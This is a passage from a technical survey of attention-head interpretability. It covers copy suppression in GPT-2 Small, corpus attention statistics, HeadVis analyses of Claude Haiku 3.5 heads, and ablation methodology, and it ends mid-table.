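The headline figure of 76.9% is the effect explained, which is a ratio of two averages. A few positions can dominate both averages, so the figure does not mean that the head performs copy suppression 76.9% of the time. Suppose that mean ablation produces a KL divergence of 5 at one position in 100 and 0.01 at each of the other 99. An account that is perfect at that one position and useless at the others leaves a total divergence of 0.99 out of 5.99, so it explains 83% of the effect even though it is right about only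 1% of positions.

Nothing suggests that the real case is this extreme, but CSPA did explain a larger share of the head's effect in the groups where that effect was larger. It explained 88.1% in the top group and 76.9% overall, so it must have explained less than 76.9% in the other 99 groups combined.

McDougall and colleagues also scored CSPA by its effect on loss, in two ways. They first averaged the change in loss across positions, letting increases and decreases cancel, and found that CSPA explained 82%. They then averaged the size of the change, ignoring its sign, and the share dropped to 45%. An invented example with two positions shows how the two scores can come apart:

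| | Change in loss after mean ablation | Change in loss after CSPA |
|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Position 2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Average change | +0.1 | 0 |
| Average size of change | 0.2 | 0.1 |

CSPA explains 100% of the head's effect here when measured by the average change, because its two errors cancel, but 50% when measured by the average size. Cancellation is a serious concern for head 10.7, which raised the loss almost as often as it lowered it. McDougall and colleagues think the low score comes mainly from the many positions where the head matters little. CSPA explained 73.3% of the effect, measured by the average size, in the 1% of positions where the loss changed most.

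KL divergence also has a limitation, since it can be small even when the loss changes a lot. If the correct next token has a probability of 0.001 and removing the head halves it, leaving the proportions among the other tokens unchanged, the loss rises by 0.69 but the KL divergence is only about 0.0002. CSPA is likely to miss such cases because it keeps only the source tokens to which the model already assigns high probability, and the omission barely affects the KL score.

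*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) argues that if the original model predicts the true distribution of next tokens almost perfectly, an ablation raises average loss by about the average KL divergence from the original model. This is because average loss equals a constant plus the KL divergence between the true distribution and the model's predictions. This may be why 82% and 76.9% are so close. The argument holds only for averages, so it doesn't imply agreement at individual positions, which is where the 45% comes from.

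If the score is specific to copy suppression, heads that do other things should score low. McDougall and colleagues tested this by running the ablations on every head in layers 9 to 11. CSPA explained more for 10.7 than for any other head, but the QK and OV restrictions also preserved more than 50% of the effect for many of the others, probably because the restrictions suit late heads in general. A name mover, for instance, attends to a name that the model is already predicting, so the QK restriction would hardly affect it. The baseline for 10.7's score of 76.9% is therefore well above zero, and the score would be weak evidence without the weight tables and the examples from real text.

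These results support the claim that head 10.7 mainly performs copy suppression at positions where it has a large effect. The evidence is much weaker for the many positions where its effect is small.

### What makes the head attend

The QK restriction left the attention weights alone, so McDougall and colleagues also tried a stricter test. They recalculated the head's attention to each source token using only the part of the stream along that token's unembedding vector, and left the OV side untouched. This preserved only 25% of the effect. It should have changed little if the head attends to "love" simply because the stream contains the unembedding vector of "love".

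The worst failures often involved proper nouns. The intact model attended most to a capitalised word nine times as often as the altered model did. To address this, McDougall and colleagues let the query include the unembedding vectors of related tokens, such as plurals and capitalised forms, and fitted two numbers for each token in the vocabulary to adjust how strongly the head attends to it. These changes brought the figure to 61% but required roughly 100,000 fitted numbers. They evaluated the result on text they had not used for fitting.

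The repaired version still made large errors (a KL divergence of at least 0.1) at 57 of 6,000 positions. At 39 of those, the head attended most to a capitalised word. McDougall and colleagues take this to mean that their approximation missed cases of copy suppression, not that the head was doing something else. That is plausible, since names are a natural target for copying, but it is an inference from what the failures look like.

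The IOI task shows more about what is missing. There, head 10.7 attends to "Mary" mainly because of what name movers 9.6 and 9.9 have written to the residual stream. McDougall and colleagues split each name mover's output into a part along the unembedding vector of "Mary" and a part perpendicular to it. For both heads, the perpendicular part mattered slightly more to 10.7's attention. The researchers don't know what this part represents. On OpenWebText, it tended to matter most in the same places as the unembedding part, which makes an unrelated second function less likely.

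The effective embedding also captured the keys imperfectly. At the positions where the head helped most, its average attention to the important source tokens was 0.21. Replacing those tokens' keys with only the part along the effective embedding typically lowered that attention by 0.09. McDougall and colleagues reduced the typical drop to 0.06 with a vector taken from a run in which each position could attend only to itself and the first token.

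An unembedding vector is enough to direct the head's attention in an idealised setting, according to the weights, but the interventions show that the head also uses other information on real text. With McDougall and colleagues' account, someone could recognise what the head had done in a given case. To predict when the head will act, and how strongly, they would need to know what else is in the query.

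### Related words and other models

The OV circuit also suppresses variants of the source token, so its effect is broader than the name "copy suppression" suggests. In 42% of high-attention position pairs, the source token was among the ten tokens the head suppressed most but was not the top one. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was a variant of the source token. After a passage about America's private "prisons", the head attended to "prisons" and suppressed "prison" most. GPT-2 also has separate tokens for a word with and without a leading space, and it splits some words differently depending on that space. In a text that began with "Berkeley", split into "Ber" and "keley", the head attended to "keley" and suppressed the single token for " Berkeley".

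Related words have similar vectors, so some of this suppression would happen anyway. But the average cosine similarity between the source token and the variant that the head suppressed most was only 0.52, where 1 means the same direction. McDougall and colleagues concluded that vector similarity is only part of the explanation and suggested "semantic copy suppression" as a better name. The OV restriction in CSPA keeps only the direction of the exact source token, so semantic copy suppression may account for some of the effect that CSPA fails to explain.

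Other models have similar heads, but the evidence for them is weaker. McDougall and colleagues repeated the QK test on every head in GPT-2 Medium, and the two that stood out were among the three that lowered the correct name most in IOI. They also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia, whose embedding and unembedding matrices are separate. In Llama-2, they used effects on OpenWebText to identify candidates such as head 26.28 in the 7-billion-parameter model and head 30.24 in the 13-billion-parameter model. These effects were much smaller than those in GPT-2 Small. They suggest that models with more heads spread the behaviour across them. If that is right, ablating one head in a larger model would capture only a fraction of the behaviour, and a score as high as head 10.7's may be hard to obtain.

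### Tests by other researchers

The clearest later test came from work on prompts that state a falsehood. Ortu and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small prompts such as "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". The model usually repeats "Indonesian", but heads 10.7 and 11.10 push it towards "English", and Ortu and colleagues described them as factual recall heads. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025), a replication, found that the heads favouring the true answer do so by lowering the logit of the false one. This fits copy suppression, but it also fits a head that specifically detects and suppresses false statements.

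Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, distinguished falsehood suppression from copy suppression by increasing the two heads' attention to the answer stated in the prompt. When that answer was false, multiplying the attention by ten raised the number of prompts on which GPT-2 Small gave the true answer from 412 to 5,274 out of 10,000. They then rewrote the prompts so that the first sentence stated the truth. A head that suppresses falsehoods should not affect the answers to these prompts, while a copy suppressor should make the model less likely to repeat the true answer. The share of correct answers was below 90% at five times the normal attention and below 70% at ten times.

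Another result supports this. In many of the prompts, the subject's name contains the true answer. At ten times the normal attention, the model gave the true answer on 71% of these prompts, but on only 23% of the rest. On the rest, it gave neither the true nor the false answer 45% of the time. The heads evidently remove one candidate rather than supplying the fact, and the model then gives the next candidate, which is often another word it can copy.

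Multiplying attention by ten puts a head well outside its normal range, so these numbers show the direction of its effect but not its usual size. Campregher and colleagues also found that each head's contribution varied much more with the kind of answer the prompt called for than with the kind of subject. This is a small clue about when and how strongly the head acts, which is still an open question. They didn't re-measure the 76.9% on ordinary text.

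Further support comes from *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which trained a sparse autoencoder on the combined output of all the heads in layer 10, rather than starting with individual heads, and found features for suppression. According to the autoencoder's weights, head 10.7 contributed most to the example the paper describes.

### Why a model would learn to suppress copying

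It seems wasteful for a model to copy a token in one layer and undo the copying in another. McDougall and colleagues offer three explanations, which they call speculative.

The first is overconfidence, which Wang and colleagues had also suspected. Raising the probability of a token from 0.98 to 0.99 lowers the loss by only 0.01 if the token is correct. If it is wrong, the same change halves what is left for the other tokens and raises the loss by about 0.69. A head that pulls down the leading candidate could therefore reduce the average loss. In support of this, head 10.7 makes the model's predictions more spread out, while most heads do the reverse. It also reduces a measure of overconfidence that compares the probabilities the model assigns with how often it turns out to be right. (They also write that removing the head makes the model underconfident, which contradicts this result and is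 probably a slip.)

The second explanation is specific to copying. Most words become more likely once they have appeared in a text, so early layers may learn a crude rule that promotes any word already seen. Later heads would then learn to correct the rule where it goes wrong, such as when it promotes "love" as the next word after "love and".

The third explanation depends on GPT-2's use of a single matrix for embedding and unembedding. A token's embedding, carried along the residual stream, therefore raises that token's logit, and the model would need something to stop it from predicting the current token again. This can't be the full explanation, because Pythia also has negative heads, but it could help explain why the strongest ones that McDougall and colleagues found were in GPT-2 models.

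The function words that head 10.7 fails to suppress don't help us choose among the three explanations, because all three predict these exceptions. A word like "of" has a relatively short unembedding vector, which makes both overconfident predictions and accidental repetition less likely. Seeing "of" once also doesn't make it more likely later, so there is little crude copying to correct.

Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, found a case that fits the overconfidence theory badly. They trained a one-layer model with two heads to sort lists of ten numbers. When neighbouring numbers in the sorted lists were close together, one head learned to copy numbers and the other learned to suppress them. Mean-ablating the suppressing head left accuracy unchanged but raised the loss slightly and made the predictions less certain, so the head had been making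 the model more confident. Urdshals and Urdshals suggest that such heads calibrate copying, lowering confidence when the copying head is often wrong and raising it when that head is nearly always right.

The comparison with GPT-2 Small has an acknowledged limit. The other model's two heads are in the same layer, so the suppressing head can't receive the copying head's output. The suppressing head therefore lacks the step that defines copy suppression in head 10.7, where the model's existing prediction directs the attention.

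McDougall and colleagues proposed studying models partway through training to see whether suppression develops along with copying. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) did this for IOI in *Copying Before Suppression*, using saved checkpoints of Pythia. Early in training, the models go through a phase of choosing the wrong name more often than the right one. At step 2,000, the 160-million-parameter model chose correctly between the two names on only 31.7% of prompts, below the 50% expected from guessing, although its loss on ordinary text was falling steadily.

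Dahiya and Blondin identified a set of heads that copied the repeated name ("John", in the usual example) to the output. Replacing these heads' output with an average over prompts without a repeated name increased the preference for "Mary" at every model size they tested. When they changed the name that the heads read at its first mention, the heads promoted the new name instead.

They then traced head 8.9, which does the most to prevent this error in the finished model, back through training. At step 2,000, it gave less than 1% of its attention to the second "John" and had almost no effect on that name's logit. At step 3,000, it gave 85% of its attention there and clearly lowered the logit. To test whether this change was enough to matter, they replaced only this head's weights in the step-2,000 model with those from the finished model. The average logit difference between the correct and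 the repeated name rose from −0.75 to +0.85, which is 35% of the way to its final value. The equivalent figures for the 410-million and 1-billion-parameter models were 68% and 41%. In two separately trained GPT-2 models, a head that later suppressed the repeated name also had almost no effect early in training, when the model's response to repetition was already harmful.

The second explanation predicts this order, with copying first and the correction afterwards. The order doesn't rule out the first explanation, since crude copying could be the main source of overconfident predictions. In IOI, the Pythia head lowers the wrong name's logit and improves the model's answer, whereas head 10.7 lowers the right name's logit. Both could be suppressing whichever name other heads have promoted most, but Dahiya and Blondin did not test the Pythia head on ordinary text.

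The reason a head first formed may also differ from its eventual use. McDougall and colleagues point out that the suppression of related words, for example, could have developed later. Dahiya and Blondin leave open why copying develops before suppression. Suppression may have no value until there is copying to suppress, or the order may come from the training data. They propose changing the data, or interfering with copying during training, and measuring the effect on suppression.

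## Statistics and samples of attention over a corpus

The account of head 10.7 depended on altering the head and measuring how the model's predictions changed. A way to start that takes less compute is to run the unaltered model on a large sample of ordinary text and record where each head attends. Researchers then summarise the attention patterns with statistics or read a sample of them. One pass through the corpus covers every head in the model, so these methods are a practical way to find heads worth studying.

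### Early surveys

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, ran BERT on 1,000 random Wikipedia segments of up to 128 tokens and recorded the attention patterns of all 144 heads. BERT's heads can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. Four heads gave more than half of their attention to the previous token on average, and five gave more than half to the next one. In layers 6 to 10, over half of all attention went to the separator, a marker that follows each passage in BERT's input. The separator appears twice in a segment, so evenly spread attention would have given it about 1/64 of the total.

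Clark and colleagues suspected that a head attends to the separator when its function doesn't apply to the current word. In one head, for example, direct objects attended to their verbs, while words other than nouns mostly attended to the separator. They also calculated how sensitive BERT's loss was to each attention weight. From layer 5 onwards, small changes in attention to the separator would have had almost no effect on the loss.

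They then compared each head's most-attended word with human annotations of grammar. One head linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, compared with 40.0% for a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance. Another linked nouns to the nouns they modify with 70.4% accuracy, only slightly above the 70.2% achieved by always picking the next word.

Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. Head 4.11 had 42% of its attention between grammatically related words, the largest share of any head. But this head attends to the previous token almost regardless of the text, and 42% of adjacent tokens in their corpus were grammatically related. A statistic about grammar therefore needs a baseline that uses only position.

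### Statistics for a single head

The head worked by hand earlier gives weights of 0.73 to "cat", 0.09 to "and" and 0.18 to "the" when it reads "cat and the". The most common statistics for that last position are as follows:

| Statistic | Formula at position i | Value at "the" |
|---|---|---|
| Share on the first token | aᵢ₁ | 0.73 |
| Attention distance | Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (i − j) | 1.55 tokens |
| Entropy | −Σⱼ aᵢⱼ ln aᵢⱼ | 0.75 |
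| Normalised entropy | entropy ÷ ln(number of available positions) | 0.68 |
| Attention weighted by output | length of aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ, for each source j | 1.47, 0.09, 0.25 |

To describe a head, researchers average these values over a corpus. Vig and Belinkov define mean attention distance as

Σ aᵢⱼ (i − j) / Σ aᵢⱼ

where both sums run over every pair of positions in the corpus. The denominator matters if some attention is left out. In their sample of Wikipedia sentences, an average of 57% of attention went to the first token, and for some heads it was over 97%. They excluded this attention sink from their analysis. The same exclusion in the worked example would cut the distance from 1.55 to 0.33, so two studies can report quite different distances for the same head.

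Entropy measures how widely a head spreads its attention. It is zero when one position receives all the attention and ln n when n positions receive equal shares. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of positions, which is about 2.1 here. Raw entropy tends to rise with the length of the text, since uniform attention has an entropy of 2.3 over 10 positions and 6.9 over 1,000. Dividing by ln n corrects for length if a head always spreads its attention evenly over the whole text. But if a head always spreads its attention evenly over the last ten tokens, the normalised score falls from 1 to 0.33 as the text grows from 10 tokens to 1,000.

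Vig and Belinkov found a moderate correlation of 0.61 between entropy and distance, but high entropy doesn't imply long distance. Head 5.1 of GPT-2 Small had the longest mean distance of any head (14.2 tokens) and one of the lowest entropies (0.41). It focused on single words in repeated phrases, as an induction head would, though nobody had yet described induction heads. In reasoning models, *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) found that the link between entropy and distance weakened considerably when the comparison was limited to the first 512 tokens of each response, because much of the link had come from differences in the length of text available.

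Low entropy is also ambiguous. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of models trained on protein sequences, notes that induction heads and heads that attend at a fixed distance both tend to have low entropy. To tell them apart, one can average the attention at each distance, as *Deconstructing Attention* (2025) does for distances from zero to three tokens. The average at a distance of one is the usual score for previous-token heads.

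A researcher can also average aᵢⱼ for each token in the vocabulary, over all pairs in which that token is the key, and list the tokens with the highest averages. A similar list covers queries. Rare tokens can reach the top of such a list because of one or two occurrences, while a list based on total attention would favour common words. Vig and Belinkov used totals, but grouped tokens by part of speech and compared heads with each other. Nouns received 43% of the attention of head 9.0, compared with an average of 21% across all heads.

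### Attention weighted by output

Of these statistics, only the last in the table depends on what the head writes. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed multiplying each attention weight by the length of the vector that the OV circuit produces from the source token. When they repeated part of Clark and colleagues' survey with this measure, the separator's large share almost disappeared. Heads that attended to the separator more strongly tended to produce shorter vectors from it, with a rank correlation of −0.69, which supports the idea that attention to the separator is a way of doing nothing.

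Kobayashi and colleagues also found that BERT discounts common words in this way. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), but rarity had almost no relation to the attention weight (0.06).

The length of a head's output vector is also a better guide than first-token attention to which heads are idle. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang et al., 2025) compared 12 scores on 14 models by zeroing the heads each score marked as inactive on a given input. On average, more than 12% of heads could be zeroed while accuracy on a multiple-choice benchmark stayed within 1% of the original. A score based on first-token attention would have missed more than 7% of the inactive heads. The average length of a head's output, relative to other heads in its layer, was the best score for 8 of the models and among the best three for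 13.

A head that is inactive on one corpus may be active on another. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues cite a study of Llama-2-7B in which zeroing a head could affect the loss differently on text from Wikipedia than on text from GitHub.

The length of a contribution still doesn't capture its direction. In the worked example, the source token "the" accounts for 14% of the total length, but its contribution is (0.18, 0.18), which raises the logits of "cat" and "dog" equally and so leaves their probabilities unchanged.

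### Induction scores on random and ordinary text

Researchers compute induction scores on repeated sequences as well as on ordinary text. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026), the input is a sequence of N = 1,000 common tokens followed by an exact copy of itself. The token at position i in the copy also occurs at position i − N, so an induction head should attend to the token after that, at position i − N + 1. The score is

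I = (1 / (N − 1)) Σ a(i, i − N + 1), for i from N + 1 to 2N − 1

where a(i, j) is the attention from i to j. For A B C D E A B C D E, this averages four weights: from the second A to the first B, the second B to the first C, and so on.

Luger and colleagues instead average over the matching pairs of positions in ordinary text. The two scores are not on the same scale. Each token in the repeated sequence normally has one correct target, but in an article, "the" may already have occurred 30 times, and the attention to the 30 words that followed it can't add up to more than one. If the average includes all those pairs, the mean attention per pair is at most 1/30, and even a perfect induction head scores well below one.

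The random test has a different weakness, which is that its text has almost no structure except repetition. *Some common confusion about induction heads*, a forum post by an interpretability researcher, suggests that some heads do complicated things on natural text and fall back on induction when repetition is the only structure available. It points out that name movers 9.6 and 9.9 of GPT-2 Small are in the top 10% of heads on both prefix matching and copying. In IOI prompts, these heads attend to "Mary" from the word "to", which isn't induction.

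The random test can also miss heads that depend heavily on context. In a reply below the post, its author describes replacing the distant context in a head's input with unrelated text. This noticeably raised the loss for some heads in GPT-2 Small that had low induction scores.

A ranking of heads based only on ordinary text can miss induction heads, because their trigger is uncommon there. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks heads by how far their behavior at individual occurrences of a token departs from a prediction based on averages. Induction heads ranked in the bottom third on natural text, but on repeated text, four of them showed the largest increases of any heads in the model.

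The induction score on ordinary text avoids this by counting only places where the trigger is present, but it doesn't measure how much of a head's attention is induction. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured something closer to that share for all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, using 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. About 60% of attention went to attention sinks. Oskin sorted most of the rest into 12 categories by the attended token's position, such as the previous token, 17 to 64 tokens back, or just after the last occurrence of the current token. That last category, literal induction, received 1.7%.

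Individual heads also divided their attention among categories. For the median head, the largest category held only 23% of the attention that didn't go to sinks, and just one head came close to a single function. But this depends on how fine the categories are. When Oskin merged the 12 into four families, 191 heads counted as nearly pure readers of nearby text. The categories also mainly record position, so a head that attends to the subject of a sentence might count as reading two to eight tokens back. And induction's 1.7% of attention could still have a large effect on predictions, since induction matters most where it makes an otherwise surprising token predictable.

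### Which examples to read

Summary statistics measure only the behaviours that someone has thought to score, so researchers also read examples, usually those where the head attends most strongly. Vig and Belinkov ranked sentences by the largest single attention weight in each. In the top sentences for one head, acronyms attended to the phrases they abbreviate, and in those for another, commas attended to the place name before them. Most heads had several types of pattern among their top sentences.

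They also guessed at the purposes of heads. Head 11.10 attended from the end of a noun phrase to its main noun, for instance from "Germany" back to "prospects" in "the prospects of Anglo-American assistance in another war with Germany". They suggested that this helps the model predict the verb that comes next. Wang and colleagues later found that in IOI prompts the same head lowers the logit of the name it attends to. If it treats "prospects" in the same way, it makes the model less likely to repeat the noun, and the attention pattern would look the same as if the head were helping to predict the verb.

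Direct comparisons of sampling methods come mostly from work on learned features, whose activation at each position is a single number. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found that explanations written from the strongest examples were more concise and specific but missed many weaker activations. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) describes a known bias in image classifiers that was visible in examples from the middle of the activation range but not in the strongest ones. Some researchers now combine the strongest examples with samples from across the range. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) takes up to ten of the strongest examples for each feature and five from each quarter of its non-zero activations, then tests the explanation on different text,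 including places where the feature is inactive.

Sampling equally from every level of activation represents the corpus fairly if each level is a decile, containing a tenth of the examples. If the levels are instead equal steps in activation, the top step may contain very few examples, and equal sampling greatly over-represents them. Suppose the top step of ten contains 0.1% of the examples, and an explanation fits 90% of cases there and 10% in every other step. It then fits 18% of the sample but only about 10% of the corpus. Weighting each step by its share of the corpus before averaging corrects this.

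Random positions need no such correction, but they are inefficient for finding anything rare. If a behaviour occurs at 1 position in 100,000, the chance that a random sample of 10,000 contains no instance is

(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90

To have a 95% chance of including at least one, the sample must contain about 300,000 positions, which is far more than anyone will read.

The same calculation shows the limits of a sample with no exceptions. If a researcher checks n random positions and the true rate of exceptions to an explanation is p, the probability of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5% when p is about 3/n. Finding no exceptions in 10,000 positions therefore leaves open an exception rate of up to about 3 in 10,000, or 300,000 exceptions in a billion tokens. With 100 positions, a more realistic number for a human reader, the limit is about 3%.

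This calculation assumes that positions are independent, but neighbouring positions in one document are strongly dependent. Olsson and colleagues avoided this problem when they compared models by their loss, because they took one token from each of 10,000 texts. The calculation also applies only to random samples, so a hundred successes among the strongest examples put no limit on the rate of exceptions elsewhere.

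### HeadVis and the line width head

HeadVis, which Anthropic released in May 2026, combines these statistics with examples from a corpus. Luger and colleagues used it on Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. HeadVis first plots every head in the model as a point, with axes such as layer, entropy, induction score or previous-token score, because heads at the extremes often have a recognisable function. Selecting a head shows its top query and key tokens and a set of example texts. The released code sorts these texts into deciles by their largest attention weight, ignoring the first position, and includes examples from each decile. Hovering over a token shows where it attends.

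*HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, June 2026) announced HeadVis pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models on Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability research. Lin and Chanin computed every page on a version of the Pile, regardless of what text the model was trained on.

HeadVis also uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. For each head, HeadVis takes the pairs of positions with the longest output vectors and plots their queries, keys and outputs separately along these directions. Distinct clusters suggest that the head treats some inputs differently from others.

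One of the clearest results concerns an early-layer head that Anthropic researchers already knew from a narrow task. When Claude Haiku 3.5 writes text with lines of a fixed width, this head attends from each line break to a previous one and helps to work out how long the line is. On the wider corpus, Luger and colleagues found it doing three things:

- **Line breaks.** It attends from one line break to an earlier one, as in the original study.
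- **Years.** The tokenizer splits "1776" into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1".
- **Long words.** The tokenizer splits "interpretability" into "interpret" and "ability", and the head attends from "ability" to "interpret".

They labelled pairs of tokens with simple rules, such as a three-digit number directly after a "1", and checked where the labelled pairs fell in the PCA plots. The three behaviours formed separate clusters for queries, keys and outputs alike, which is good evidence that the head is polysemantic. They also report that the three behaviours covered most of the examples they looked at, but they don't say how many fell outside them.

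Luger and colleagues treat PCA only as a source of hypotheses, because the directions of greatest variation may not affect attention. Suppose that a head's queries fall into two groups around (1, 5) and (1, −5), while every key has zero as its second coordinate. The plot shows two clusters, but both groups have the same dot products with every key, so their attention is the same. Clusters can also exist in directions that the plot leaves out. For another of their heads, which helps the model answer multiple-choice questions, the plots showed one continuous cloud, which left open whether the head had one behaviour or several.

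Judging from the examples, the year behaviour seemed to cover 1000 to 1999. Luger and colleagues tested this by putting each year into a fixed prompt. The head attended strongly for 1000 to 1986 but not for later years. The paper doesn't explain the cut-off, and a single prompt can't show whether it falls at the same year in other contexts.

Reading strong examples didn't reveal the limit because the head hardly responds to years such as 1995. These years must be common in the corpus, but they don't appear among the head's strongest attention weights. To notice such a gap, a researcher has to sample by the proposed trigger, which here means collecting all the years and checking which ones draw little or no response. The sweep through the years did this, but the idea of testing years came from the corpus.

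### The same-set suppression head

Another middle-layer head in Claude Haiku 3.5 was harder to understand. Its top query and key tokens were mostly places, along with some people and sports teams. In one text it attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although Jason Kidd is best known for playing for the Nets. This example ruled out the obvious explanation that the head links teams to their players.

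Luger and colleagues wrote their own sentences, each containing one item that didn't belong. The head attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, rather than to Modrić, who did, and from "Europe" to Zambia in a list of otherwise European countries. They then generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities and stated that all were in a certain country, though one was foreign. In 98% of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others, compared with the 20% expected from choosing at random.

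The head's queries and keys show how this happens. Each country's query vector was taken from a short phrase naming the country, and the average over all countries was subtracted. Key vectors for cities were computed the same way. The cosine similarity between a country's query and the keys of its own cities averaged −0.47, compared with +0.01 for cities elsewhere. The head therefore gives low scores to cities in the country, which leaves more of its attention for other tokens. In the residual stream, before the head's weights are applied, a country and its own cities have a similarity of +0.17, so the weights reverse the sign.

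After working out both the behaviour and the geometry, Luger and colleagues expected to recognise the pattern in the corpus examples, as they had with the line width head, but often they couldn't. Some examples had nothing to do with places. In others, the head attended between places in the same region, with no odd one out. They concluded that they had found part of what the head does with places. The 98% figure is a success rate on sentences designed to trigger the mechanism, so it doesn't measure how often the mechanism accounts for the head's attention on ordinary text. Without the corpus, they would have had no reason to write those sentences and no way of knowing that the rule was incomplete.

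One of the puzzling examples turned out to fit the explanation. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". Earlier, the text had mentioned Chikumbuso, a Zambian charity. Luger and colleagues broke the attention score down into learned features and found that the vector at "a" contained information about Zambia. They then ranked all the model's heads by how strongly they attended from "a" to "Chikumbuso", and found an earlier head that had put the information there. The suppression head was therefore comparing Ivory Coast with Zambia, using the information stored at "a".

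To check this, they replaced "Ivory Coast" with other names. With "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08, and with Lusaka, the Zambian capital, it fell to 0.10. With the other 51 African countries, the median was 0.27. The difference between 0.27 and 0.08 supports the rule, but the much larger difference between 0.87 and 0.27 means that something else about Ivory Coast, which they didn't identify, also increased the attention to "a". A reader who classified this example by its tokens would have recorded attention from a country to an indefinite article and probably set it aside as noise.

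## Removing a head throughout a corpus

Attention statistics come from an unaltered model, so they can't establish where a head affects the prediction. To find those positions, researchers ablate the head on every text in a sample, record the change in loss or the KL divergence at each position, and read the positions where the effect is largest. McDougall and colleagues chose their examples for head 10.7 this way. This method requires no guess about what the head does, but its results depend on what replaces the head's output and how later layers react.

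### Sorting the most affected positions

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* applied this method to the heads of a small transformer with two attention layers of eight heads each, no MLP layers and about 3 million parameters. The study mean-ablated each head on 100,000 samples from the model's training data, a subset of the Pile, and kept the 1,000 positions where the loss rose most. That is about one position in 100,000 if every sample fills the model's 1,024-token context.

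A program then compared each position with four patterns, in this order, and stopped at the first that fitted:

- **Induction.** The next token completes a sequence that has already occurred in the text. For an induction head, the earlier copy of that token must also receive the most attention.
- **Brackets.** The next token closes something that the text opened earlier. This category includes quotation marks and pairs such as "neither … nor" and "Why … ?".
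- **Skip n-grams.** The tokens belong together but have a gap between them, as in "prevent … from". The program used a preset list, which the researchers compiled partly by reading the affected positions.
- **N-grams.** The tokens from the most-attended one up to the next token form a sequence that occurs in at least two of the affected positions.

Each head gets the label of the pattern that fits the most positions, even if that pattern fits only a minority of them. In the study's example, a head counts as a bracket head when 30% of its positions fit brackets, 20% fit n-grams, 10% fit skip n-grams and 40% are unexplained.

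Support for the real labels varies just as widely. Heads 1.5, 1.3 and 0.7 all received the bracket label, but brackets accounted for 98% of head 1.5's positions, 43.2% of head 1.3's and only 23.4% of head 0.7's. Another 32.6% of head 1.3's positions were skip n-grams, which leaves 24.2% for n-grams and unexplained cases together. The researchers read head 0.7's leftover positions themselves and judged that many were brackets, or something like brackets, that the program had missed, and that most of the others were skip n-grams. They report that by the end of training the patterns cover almost all the affected positions of every head, though in some cases this result depends on manual reading. Manual reading is a lenient test, since people who look for a pattern in a handful of texts often find one. The 98% figure also covers only the positions that head 1.5 affects most.

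The ranking can also distinguish heads that share a label. Heads 1.6 and 1.7 both perform induction, but the positions that depend most on 1.6 tend to involve punctuation and special characters, as in computer code.

Ablating either head 0.7 or head 1.5 damages the prediction of closing brackets, yet the two heads seem to do different jobs. Head 1.5 attends mainly to the opening bracket, while head 0.7 spreads its attention widely. To see how they interact, the study ablated a group of first-layer heads that includes 0.7, but let the change reach the output only through head 1.5. By the end of training, this raised the loss on nested brackets and had little effect on simple ones. Head 0.7 therefore probably helps supply information that head 1.5 uses. Ranking positions by the total effect of ablating a head finds those that depend on it, but a later head may write the answer there.

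### Where a head makes predictions worse

Sorting by the increase in loss selects positions where the head helped. McDougall and colleagues measured direct effects on a random sample of OpenWebText to see how often heads make the prediction worse. Almost all the heads in layers 9 to 11 of GPT-2 Small did so on more than 25% of completions. Heads 8.10 and 9.5 did so on more than half, although both helped on average.

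For example, a head that lowers the loss by 0.05 at 40 positions and raises it by 0.02 at another 60 does harm at most of them but still lowers the average loss by 0.008. The 25% figure also gives small and large harmful effects equal weight, so it doesn't measure how much damage the heads do.

A head may perform the same function at positions where it harms the prediction as at positions where it helps. For example, suppose an induction head raises the logit of "sat" after a second "The cat". This helps if the text repeats itself and does harm if the text continues with "slept". A researcher who reads only the helpful cases would always see the text repeat, and might wrongly conclude that the head detects when a text is about to repeat itself. Researchers can avoid this mistake by ranking positions by KL divergence or by the absolute change in loss, and checking whether the proposed description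 also predicts the failures.

### What to put in the head's place

Before choosing a replacement value, a researcher has to check that the code removes the intended head. Most implementations place the outputs of a layer's heads side by side and then multiply them by one output matrix, which mixes them. Zeroing a head's slots before that multiplication removes the head, but zeroing the same slots afterwards removes part of every head's contribution. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared the two methods on a copying task and found that the resulting effects were almost uncorrelated (0.057). None of the five most important heads by one method were in the top five by the other.

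The value that replaces the head's output also matters. Suppose a model predicts either "cat" or "dog", and the logit of "dog" minus the logit of "cat" equals the head's output minus 4. The head outputs 2 on nine texts out of ten and 22 on the tenth. The intact model therefore gives "dog" a probability of 0.12 on most texts and almost 1 on the rest.

| Replacement | Value | Probability of "dog" | Average KL divergence |
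|---|---|---|---|
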